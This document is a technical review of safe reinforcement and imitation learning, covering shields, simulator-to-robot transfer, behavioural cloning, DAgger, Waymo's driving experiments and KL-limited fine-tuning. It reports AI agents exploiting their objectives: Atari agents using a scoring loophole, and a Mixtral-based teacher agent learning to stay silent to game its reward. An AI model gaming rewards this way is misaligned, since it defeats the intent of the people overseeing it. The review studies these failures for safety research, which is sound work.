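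Goodall and Belardinelli suggest starting from safe data, such as recordings of an expert, because their method offers few guarantees early in training. Recorded human behaviour can also provide the first version of a world model. But safe recordings contain few accidents. He et al. noticed a related problem in their agents. The agent with the exact shield had a less accurate world model than the one with the latent shield, possibly because it had never entered an unsafe state and so could not learn what one looked like.

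Another option is a robust shield, which uses cautious intervals to treat an action as dangerous until enough data show otherwise. The agent is therefore careful before it has an accident. But the shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from an untried one. Brorholt and colleagues found that their agent could get stuck near the first acceptable route, so they let it ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. Ignoring the shield this often means about five unprotected choices in a 100-step episode, which would be hard to justify for a real aircraft.

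Designers can also supply prior knowledge, such as the map of possible outcomes. The map lets a shield account for an accident that has never happened, but only if the designers included it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that can learn the map from sampled transitions, provided the designers state a minimum probability for any outcome that can occur. If that minimum is 1%, an outcome that has not appeared in 500 attempts is probably impossible, since the chance of missing it every time would be at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Accidents rarer than the stated minimum can go unnoticed, and the agent still has to make the 500 attempts.

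The shield in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) requires no prior knowledge of the system. It builds a simplified model from the agent's accidents and blocks actions similar to those that caused them. It allows actions it has no data on, because blocking them would stop the agent from learning. The shield reduced the number of undesired events during training, but the first accident of each kind still has to happen, which may be acceptable if it only damages a robot but not if it injures a person.

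### From a simulator to a real robot

Training in an inexact simulator avoids the danger of collecting data, but the finished policy can do much worse on a real machine. *UniBYD* (2025), a method for teaching robotic hands to handle objects, had success rates above 95% in simulation but averaged 62% on a real robot.

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers train the agent in many versions of the simulator, each with slightly different physical properties, in the hope that the real world resembles one of them. This can make a policy more reliable, but it does not guarantee safety, because the agent only has to meet the safety limit on average across the versions. Suppose the limit is 6 and a policy has a cost of 2 in half the versions and 8 in the other half. Its average of 5 is within the limit, but the policy will exceed the limit if the real robot behaves like the second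 half.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a penalty wherever the versions disagree. At each step of training, several versions of the simulator predict the next state from the same state and action. The training cost becomes

*c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a)*,

where *c* is the ordinary safety cost, *v* measures how widely the predictions vary, and *λ* sets how much this counts. The agent learns to avoid situations in which the simulator is unreliable. The reasoning is the same as for a robust shield, which also treats uncertainty as risk, but here the caution is built into the policy and nothing checks its actions after training.

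The SPiDR experiments used a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with policies trained only in simulation. Ordinary domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but clearly broke it on both real machines, while SPiDR stayed within the limit on both. With SPiDR, the Go1 completed every trial without falling, whereas with RAMU, an earlier method for coping with an uncertain model, it followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

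The extra caution reduced performance only slightly in these tests, and the race car did better with it because the more aggressive policy often overshot its target. Elsewhere, an agent trained this way may avoid places that are safe and rewarding in reality but uncertain in simulation. The safety limit also applies to expected total cost, so unsafe events can still occur when the agent stays within it.

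Disagreement between simulators is an imperfect sign of error, because simulators that all leave out the same physical effect can agree and still be wrong. As and colleagues tested such a case by training a simulated race car without some of the effects present in the test environment, and SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit. However, their formal guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the true gap between simulator and reality, and measuring that gap takes data from the real system.

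## Learning to drive from human demonstrations

Recordings of people driving come from real roads, so an agent that learns from them avoids the gap between simulator and reality. Researchers have worked on driving since the 1980s, so it is also a good task for testing the claim that imitators fail in new situations.

### ALVINN and behavioural cloning

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version on artificial road images instead of human driving. Each of the 1,200 images was paired with the steering direction that would bring the van back to the middle of the road. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. But when the artificial roads had gentler curves than the test road, the network had trouble with sharp bends.

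In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes a later version that learned from a person at the wheel. The input was a 30 × 32 pixel camera image, and the target was the person's current steering direction. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could follow the same road, including parts it had never seen, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. They drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they reached a difficult intersection.

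This is behavioural cloning. Given *N* recorded pairs of a state *sᵢ* and the demonstrator's action *aᵢ*, it looks for the policy *π* with the lowest average loss,

*L(π) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)*.

The function *ℓ* measures how far the policy's action is from the demonstrator's. For a steering angle, it can be the squared difference. For a choice between separate actions, such as braking or not braking, it can be the 0–1 loss, which is 0 if the policy's action matches the demonstrator's and 1 otherwise. Another common choice is the log loss, −ln *π(aᵢ | sᵢ)*, which is small if the policy gives the demonstrator's action a high probability. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%.

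None of these losses accounts for harm. The squared difference, for example, is the same whether the learner steers two degrees too far to the right on an empty road or next to a cyclist.

Pomerleau anticipated another problem with training the network on human driving. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings never show how to steer back from the edge. The network needs to know this because it will occasionally drift. For every camera image, his software therefore made 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.75 metres to the left or right of its true position, and corrected the steering direction for each.

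Long straight stretches caused a similar difficulty, because the network would lose its ability to take curves. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a pool of 200 training images and replaced 15 at a time, including ten that the network already handled well.

ALVINN generalised to new stretches of road partly because Pomerleau had added views of the road that the demonstrations lacked. He could do this because simple geometry determines how the road looks from half a metre further left, but we have no such formula for predicting how a pedestrian would have reacted if the van had come closer.

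### How one mistake leads to others

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a drive lasts *T* steps, and each step costs between 0 (good) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the states that the demonstrator visits, the imitator picks a different action with an average probability of *ε*. The bound then follows in four steps:

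1. Until its first mistake, the imitator does what the demonstrator would do, so it stays in familiar states.
2. The chance of at least one mistake during the drive is at most the sum of the chances at each step, *Tε*.
3. A mistake can take the imitator to a state that the demonstrator never visited. The training data contain nothing about such states, so in the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds up to at most *T*.
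4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most *Tε × T = T²ε*.

If *J* stands for the expected total cost and *π\** for the demonstrator's policy, the result is

*J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε*.

On a drive of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.001 per step, the chance of a mistake is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. A mistake adds at most 100 units of cost, so the expected cost is at most 0.1 × 100 = 10. If mistakes did not compound, each would add 1 unit and the drive would continue as before, so the expected cost would be only 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. On a drive twice as long, the bound rises to 40, and the expected cost without compounding rises to 0.2.

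The figure of 10 assumes that mistakes happen right at the start. If they are equally likely at every step, some come too late to do much damage and the bound drops to about 5, but it still grows with the square of the length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the damage grows this quickly.

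Many driving mistakes are less serious, because the driver can correct them. Ross and colleagues express this with a number *u*, the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The bound then becomes

*J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε*.

If a mistake adds at most 5 units of cost before the car is back on course, the bound for the same drive is 0.5. If the car goes over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the second bound is then no better than the first. The second bound also uses a different *ε*, the imitator's error rate in the states it visits itself. Recordings of the demonstrator do not cover those states.

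### DAgger: asking the demonstrator again

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to collect the missing data:

1. Record the demonstrator and train a first policy by behavioural cloning.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

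The researchers tested DAgger in *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each image. The policy was a linear formula that turned the pixels of a shrunken image into a steering command five times a second. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 images.

With ordinary behavioural cloning, extra laps by the human did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which also let the learner influence where it got advice, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

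In a second experiment, in *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. Its recordings therefore never showed how to get away from one, and the cloned policy often got stuck standing right against an obstacle. DAgger's policy got stuck in the same places at first, but the planning program supplied the correct action there, and the policy learned to jump free.

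DAgger needs the demonstrator again because a new policy makes new mistakes, and nobody can predict where these will lead. This took little time in the racing game, where 15 laps at five images a second come to about 50 minutes. But the number of rounds in the theoretical guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

DAgger also gives up some of the safety of pure imitation, since a half-trained policy has to drive. The game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but in a real car, a person would have to be ready to take over. These takeovers can also serve as training data.

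### When cloning errors need not grow

The *T²ε* bound adds up single-step error rates, so it can greatly overstate the danger. Suppose two imitators both have an error rate of 0.001 on drives of 100 steps. One makes isolated mistakes, so up to one drive in ten contains a mistake. The other gets everything wrong in one drive in a thousand and copies the rest perfectly. The second imitator's expected extra cost is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

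So the important figure is the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that cloning with the log loss can keep this chance low however long the run is. With *n* demonstrations, the imitator's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

*8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n*, with probability at least *1 − δ*.

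Here *R* is the largest possible total reward for a run, and *|Π|* is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The number of steps does not appear in the bound, so with a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and *δ* = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 14% of *R* whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The demonstrator's policy is among those the learner can choose.** This condition is called realizability.
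- **The learner uses the same parameters at every step.** If it has a separate policy for each step, ln *|Π|* grows with the length of the run.
- **The demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state.** Otherwise the main error term shrinks with the square root of *n* instead of with *n*, so improvement takes far more demonstrations.
- **The total reward has a fixed upper limit.** If every step can earn a reward of 1, *R* grows with the length of the run and so does the bound, but only in proportion to the length and not to its square.

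Under these conditions, DAgger's extra questions give it no general advantage. Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can improve on their bound for every set of policies, but they expect interaction to help in many practical cases.

In their experiments, longer runs did not noticeably increase the imitator's shortfall in a simulated walking task or in the Atari game *BeamRider*. The shortfall rose only slightly in a simple car-racing task, and more clearly in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complex policy.

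The demonstrators in these experiments were neural networks with the same design as the imitators, so the first assumption was guaranteed to hold. It is doubtful for human drivers, who act on sounds and memories that a camera does not record. If even the best available policy sometimes disagrees with the demonstrator, the standard bound again multiplies the remaining error by the number of steps.

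### Why steering is harder to copy than pressing a button

An imitator can press the same button as the demonstrator, but it can hardly ever turn a wheel by exactly the same angle. If the person steers 10 degrees and the imitator steers 10.01, a test for identical actions counts a mistake. A guarantee based on exact matches is therefore useless for steering, because an imitator that is always nearly right would be counted wrong at every step.

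Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measure the distance between the imitator's action and the demonstrator's, and prove that small distances can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They construct tasks of *H* steps in which the imitator's error when deployed is at least proportional to 1.05^*H* times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^*H* is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

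This can happen even in a stable system, where small disturbances die out if nobody does anything. For example, the recordings could fit either of two vehicles, each with its own expert driver, with no way to tell which vehicle they came from. Each expert's corrections keep that expert's vehicle steady but would make the other one swerve more and more. Leaving the wheel alone would be stable in both, but it would not copy the expert. An imitator that copies closely enough will therefore destabilise one of the two vehicles.

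The theorem applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state and are either deterministic or add the same random noise everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues found several ways around it:

- *Action chunking*: the policy commits to several actions at a time instead of reacting at every step.
- *Diffusion policies*: a network produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages.
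- *More varied data*: if the demonstrations cover enough of the states around the expert's usual path, even simple cloning avoids the problem.

In their simulation, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary behavior cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. But if disturbances grow on their own, as they do when you balance a broom on your hand, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in the worst case.

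The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Foster and colleagues assume that the learner can match the demonstrator's actions exactly, or at least their probabilities. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the learner can only come close, and that it doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. A learner that knew this could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

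Exponential growth is also a worst case. The walking task of Foster and colleagues had continuous actions, and its errors did not grow with the length of the run. Engineers know fairly well how a car responds to steering, and they can divide steering angles into a limited number of options. But this introduces small rounding errors, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that these can compound too.

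### Causal confusion

An imitator can also predict the demonstrator's actions well by relying on something that usually accompanies those actions but does not cause them. Researchers call this causal confusion.

The first ALVINN contained a trap of this kind. Besides steering, the network had to output whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and one of its inputs was this value for the previous image. The value rarely changes from one image to the next, so the network could have been right almost every time by copying it and ignoring the image. The input was always correct during training, but on a real drive it would be the network's own previous output, so the network could repeat a single mistake indefinitely. Pomerleau avoided this by feeding random values into that input early in training, which forced the network to use the image.

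More recordings don't solve the problem if they all contain the same coincidence. The agent has to see what happens when it acts on the wrong clue, either on the road or in a simulator.

### Waymo's combination of imitation and reinforcement learning

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested imitation on a much larger scale in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. Most of them worked at Waymo, a self-driving car company. They cut data from more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments and used these to train policies in a simulator.

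They ranked segments by difficulty with a classifier that predicted whether one of Waymo's planning programs would have a collision or near-miss in the same situation. People had labelled about 86,000 examples to train the classifier.

Their method, BC-SAC, trains one policy on two objectives at once:

*expected discounted reward + λ × average log-probability of the demonstrators' actions*.

The first part uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). The second part is behavioural cloning with the log loss, and *λ* sets its weight. The reward contains only two safety rules. The agent loses points when it is less than a metre from another road user, and when it is less than a metre from the edge of the road or beyond it. The closer it gets, the more it loses. Everything else about driving, such as keeping to a lane or stopping at a red light, has to come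 from the demonstrations.

Both objectives guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover, and the reward guides it in other situations. The agent makes its mistakes in simulation, so the method also needs a simulator and a written definition of what is unsafe.

The table shows how often each policy hit something or left the road during a segment. All four learned from the hardest tenth of the training data. "Progress" is the distance covered on general driving relative to the human driver.

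| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | General driving | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in a simulator (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only (SAC) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Both combined (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

(The general driving segments came from a separate dataset, which is why some policies failed there more often than in the hardest half.)

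MGAIL also imitates people, but it lets the policy drive in the simulator during training, so the policy learns from the results of its own mistakes. In the hardest scenarios, MGAIL alone reduced failures by about a quarter compared with cloning. Adding a safety reward cut the remaining failures by 38%, the improvement Lu and colleagues emphasise, which brought the total reduction to 55%.

On general driving, MGAIL failed slightly less often than the combined method, BC-SAC. The reward therefore helped mainly in dangerous situations, where examples are scarce. It also made the agent more hesitant, so that BC-SAC covered only 88% of the human driver's distance. Lu and colleagues found that a small additional reward for progress largely solved this with little loss of safety, while a large one led to more failures.

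Compounding errors probably do not explain most of the cloned policy's failures. A segment has only 150 steps, and the policy was trained with a log loss to choose among 217 combinations of steering and acceleration, a set-up close to the one Foster and colleagues analysed. The choice of training data made a bigger difference. When the cloned policy trained on all 6.4 million segments, it failed in 9.74% of the hardest scenarios. When it trained on 400,000 difficult segments, it failed in 5.79%. Some of this gap may arise because the difficult training and test segments came from the same period. With only the hardest 40,000 segments, the cloned policy's failure rate rose to 7.66%, whereas BC-SAC, trained on the same segments, failed in 3.61%.

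These percentages are not real crash rates. In the simulator, other cars and pedestrians replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the agent. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of the combined method by cause. In 15 of them, another road user ran into the agent because the agent was no longer where the human driver had been. The results are weak evidence about the cars now on the road because they date from 2022 and come only from simulation.

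### Why safe demonstrations contain little danger

Good drivers brake early, keep their distance and stay in their lane, so recordings of their driving contain few dangerous situations. The safer the demonstrator, the less an imitator can learn about what to do when a crash is imminent. Examples of recovering from a mistake are even rarer, because the driver has to make the mistake first.

The cloning loss adds to the problem because it weights each situation by how often it occurs. If one step in a thousand is dangerous, a policy that errs on every dangerous step and copies the driver perfectly everywhere else has an error rate of 0.001, which looks excellent. Recording more of the same kind of driving doesn't change that rate, though it gives the learner more dangerous examples to learn from.

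Engineers could ask people to demonstrate near-crashes, but this would expose the drivers to the harm that imitation is meant to avoid. Lu and colleagues mention a project that deliberately crashed a drone in many different ways and used the recordings to train a more reliable policy. Crashing a drone is affordable, but cars need a cheaper source of failures. Pomerleau's shifted images supplied examples of lane-keeping errors, and Waymo's simulator supplied examples of collisions, though only with road users who never reacted.

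## When an imitator outperforms the people it copied

Plain behavioural cloning usually limits an agent to the skill of its demonstrators, since a perfect copy of a person performs only as well as that person. But an agent can outperform its demonstrators if it averages out their mistakes, works out what they were trying to achieve, or keeps learning by trial and error afterwards. Each of these makes the agent behave differently from the demonstrators, and the more its behaviour differs, the less we can tell from their recordings whether it is safe.

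### Why exact copying sets a ceiling

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove the limit for an agent that copies several people. In their model, a randomly chosen demonstrator picks the action in each state, and the agent has unlimited data. Training with the log loss then produces the average of the *k* demonstrators' policies,

*π(a | s) = (1/k) Σ πᵢ(a | s)*.

The agent's expected reward is therefore the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, which can't be higher than the best demonstrator's. If three demonstrators earn 40, 50 and 60, the agent earns 50 on average.

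The proof treats each decision separately and assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the data for any state. If demonstrators mostly recorded the situations they handle best, even an imitator that copied the data exactly might outperform each of them.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three chess players each choose a bad move 30% of the time. An exact copy follows one of them at random, so it also errs 30% of the time. If it follows the majority instead, and the players make their mistakes independently, it errs only when at least two of them do:

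*3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216*, or 21.6%.

If eleven players each make mistakes 30% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time.

An imitator can hold this vote without knowing who played which move, because it has learned how often people choose each move in a position and only has to pick the most common one. Engineers control how strongly it favors common moves with a setting called the temperature, *τ*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *τ* = 1, the imitator copies the players' frequencies. If 70% of them chose one move and 30% another, it picks the more common move 84% of the time at *τ* = 0.5 and almost always at *τ* = 0.1.

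Zhang and colleagues tested this by training neural networks on chess games from the website Lichess. Each network's training data contained only games between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in a written record of the game, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to measure its rating.

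The networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. They beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000 network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, and different players make different blunders.

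The network capped at 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the players it learned from were too similar, and they found less variety in the stronger group's moves, at least in positions common enough to compare. Random mistakes may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between those rated 1500 and 2000.

They also caution that the method removes errors and offers no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this removal of errors "skill denoising" and distinguish it from "skill selection" and "skill generalization". In their tests, several kinds of variety in the data again helped the model outperform the simulated experts it learned from.

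Averaging makes the agent only slightly less safe, because in a familiar state it only does what many of the demonstrators did. However, it removes rare good actions along with rare bad ones. If one driver in three slows down before a blind driveway, an agent that follows the majority never will. It will also keep any bad habit that most drivers share.

### Working out the goal from ranked demonstrations

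A beginner's attempts can show what the beginner is trying to do, even if none of them succeeds. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover this goal as a reward function, which an agent can then maximise by ordinary reinforcement learning. The usual versions look for a reward function that makes the demonstrations appear nearly optimal, so the agent learns to do about as well as the demonstrator. They also leave the goal ambiguous, because some reward functions fit any demonstrations at all. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

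Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use a ranking to resolve this. Their method, T-REX, takes demonstrations sorted from worst to best and trains a neural network to give each state a reward. If the rewards in demonstrations *i* and *j* add up to *Rᵢ* and *Rⱼ*, the network's predicted probability that *j* is better is

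*P(j better than i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))*.

Total rewards of 3 and 5, for example, give an 88% probability that the second demonstration is better. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the ranking. The network can then score play that is better than anything in the recordings, as long as whatever separated the good demonstrations from the bad ones still matters.

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations by partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores. The network received the screen images with the score and number of lives hidden. They then trained a new agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

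Their second method, D-REX, does not need to be given a ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, clone the demonstrator, then make the clone worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. They assume that more random actions mean worse play. For Atari, they ran the clone 20 times at each of five noise levels, which gave 100 ranked recordings, and trained a reward network on these as in T-REX.

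The two methods started from different demonstrations:

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| *Breakout* | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| *Enduro* | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| *Hero* | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| *Pong* | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| *Q\*bert* | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
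| *Seaquest* | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| *Space Invaders* | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven. Cloning alone scored below the average demonstration in four of the seven games used for D-REX. Each result in the table comes from the best of three training runs, chosen by the true score, which someone with only demonstrations would not have.

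Many of these demonstrations were poor, which made them easier to beat. When novices gave the demonstrations, T-REX beat the best person in three of five games but scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game like *Hero*. T-REX also worked despite some errors in the ranking. When paid online workers ranked the 12 agent demonstrations, they ordered between 59% and 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

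Brown, Goo and Niekum give a condition under which an agent is certain to beat the demonstrator. The demonstrator must fall short of the best possible return by more than

*e + 2d / (1 − γ)*,

where *e* measures how far the trained agent's behaviour is from optimal and *d* is the largest error in the learned reward in any state. With *γ* = 0.99 and *d* = 0.01, the second term is 2. A reward function that is off by only a hundredth per step could therefore cancel an improvement of 2 points in total return.

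The condition covers every state, including those that no demonstration reached, where the learned reward is least reliable. In *Pong*, T-REX's reward network gave higher rewards to long games that nobody clearly won. In *Q\*bert*, the T-REX agent found a repeatable way to score points that was not in any demonstration, by luring an enemy off the edge, and the D-REX agent used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. These tricks raised the true score, but a robot with the same freedom to depart from its demonstrations could find a dangerous shortcut that its demonstrator never considered.

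Safe demonstrations contain few examples of danger. D-REX partly solves this problem, because a clone that acts at random has plenty of accidents. In *Seaquest*, the network learned to give a large penalty when the submarine was about to hit an enemy. On a real machine, however, someone would have to let those accidents happen. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also questions whether more noise always means worse performance in complex tasks.

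### Reinforcement learning after imitation

The best-known example of practice after imitation is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. Human games were therefore a useful start but not necessary. Go is unusual because its rules provide an exact simulator and losing a game harms nobody.

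Robots have to practise with real objects. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, trained robot arms on eight tasks, including pouring, bowling, folding towels and folding boxes. The training had several stages:

1. A person operates the robot remotely, and a policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. The robot runs the policy, and the software improves it from the recorded runs before the robot tries again.
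3. The policy learns directly from its latest attempts for a short time, to remove the remaining rare failures.

The better of two imitation methods succeeded in 68% of trials on average. The success rate was 92% after the second stage, and the robots succeeded in all 1,000 test trials after the third. Most tasks had 50 trials for each version of the final policy, and 50 successes out of 50 are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

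Lei and colleagues compared the robot with its demonstrator on one task, pushing a T-shaped block into position. The robot succeeded 20 times in the time the demonstrator took to succeed 17 times. But the demonstrator was working by remote control, which adds delay and encourages slow movements, so the robot may not be faster than a person working by hand.

The demonstrations took 12.5 hours in total, and the robots practiced for about 85 hours. People spent more than 12.5 hours on the work, because in all tasks but one a person also had to mark each successful attempt.

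The reward also favoured speed by subtracting a little for every step. A person may move slowly because remote control is awkward or because a glass is nearby, and a reward for speed discourages both kinds of slowness. The success rate would not show whether the robot had become less careful, because it measures whether the robot finished the task, not whether it did so safely. Waymo's driving agent, which combined imitation with a reward, had explicit penalties for near-collisions.

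### Limiting how far the policy can move

The usual remedy is to limit how far the improved policy *π* can diverge from the imitated policy *β*. Engineers commonly measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / β(a) )*.

Suppose the imitated policy takes a risky action once in 1,000 times and the improved policy takes it half the time. The KL divergence of the improved policy from the imitated one is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.999), or about 2.8. If the imitated policy never takes the action, the divergence is infinite whenever the improved policy has any chance of taking it. For this reason, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prefer KL divergence to total variation distance in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). A limit on total variation would let the agent take an action that the demonstrator never takes, as long as it did so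 rarely enough.

The KL limit restricts actions according to how unusual they are, so it discourages excellent and disastrous moves equally if no demonstrator ever made them. A tight limit therefore keeps the agent near the demonstrators' level, which reinforcement learning was supposed to let it exceed. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports that a KL limit can stop an agent from learning altogether, and proposes a different type of imitated policy to avoid this.

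Lei and colleagues instead used "clipped" updates, which remove the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set factor in one update. This makes training more stable, but many small updates can still move the policy far from the demonstrations.

A more serious weakness is that *β* is only a model of the demonstrator. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that the person would never take, so it gives them some probability. If it gives such an action a probability of 1%, an improved policy that also takes the action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised imitator, a policy can earn close to the maximum reward after some simple, unprecedented event while staying within a modest KL limit. Adding demonstrations reduces the problem very slowly,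 because new kinds of events keep occurring.

They tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher, and its reward depended on how positive a simulated student's replies were. The imitated policy was unmodified Mixtral, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation. With a budget of 10, an agent can always produce a pattern that the imitated policy would produce in only about one of every 22,000 conversations.

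With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so silence was safer than risking an unhappy reply. The agent used much of its budget to start the silence but very little to continue it, because Mixtral predicts that a repeated pattern will go on. Another language model compared the conversations and rated unmodified Mixtral better than this agent 89% of the time. Silence does little harm, but the experiment shows that an agent can make an unlikely behaviour its usual one without exceeding its budget.

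Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It considers every plausible model of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. Suppose one model of a driver predicts braking with 90% probability and swerving with 10%, while another predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator then brakes with 60% probability, swerves with 10%, and asks a person the remaining 30% of the time. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator gives zero probability to any action the person would never take. Limiting the learner's KL divergence from the imitator then works at least as well as limiting its divergence from the person.

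The imitator needs to ask less often over time, but someone has to be available to answer. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large neural network. Training several networks and comparing their predictions could approximate one, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the networks might overlook the same possibility.

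## A human who blocks and penalises unsafe actions in Atari games

In Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), which Saunders and colleagues tested on three Atari games in 2017, a person watches every step of early training and blocks unsafe actions before they reach the game. A neural network called the Blocker then learns from the person's decisions and takes over the watching. The agent's safety therefore does not depend on its own judgement of when to ask for help, as it would if it asked only when unsure.

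### From a human supervisor to an automatic one

Nothing that happens in an Atari game does real harm, so the researchers declared one outcome in each game to be a catastrophe:

- In *Pong*, a table tennis game, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen.
- In *Space Invaders*, where the player shoots at descending aliens, the agent must not shoot the barriers that protect it.
- In *Road Runner*, where a coyote chases a bird, the agent must not lose a life on the first level.

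Training had three stages:

1. A new agent played a slowed-down version of the game for about 4.5 hours while one of the researchers, as supervisor, blocked, replaced and penalised its unsafe actions. The software recorded every state and proposed action, and whether the supervisor had blocked it.
2. The game paused while the Blocker learned to predict the supervisor's decisions from the screen image and the proposed action.
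3. The Blocker took over, and the agent played at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker went on checking every action for as long as the agent ran.

The Blocker also needs a replacement for each blocked action. In *Pong*, it always moved the paddle up. In *Space Invaders*, it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In *Road Runner*, the agent chose again until the Blocker accepted its choice. The Blocker always accepted the action it rated least dangerous, so the agent always had a move. A fixed replacement works in *Pong* because moving up always takes the paddle away from the forbidden zone, but few real tasks have one action that is safe in every emergency.

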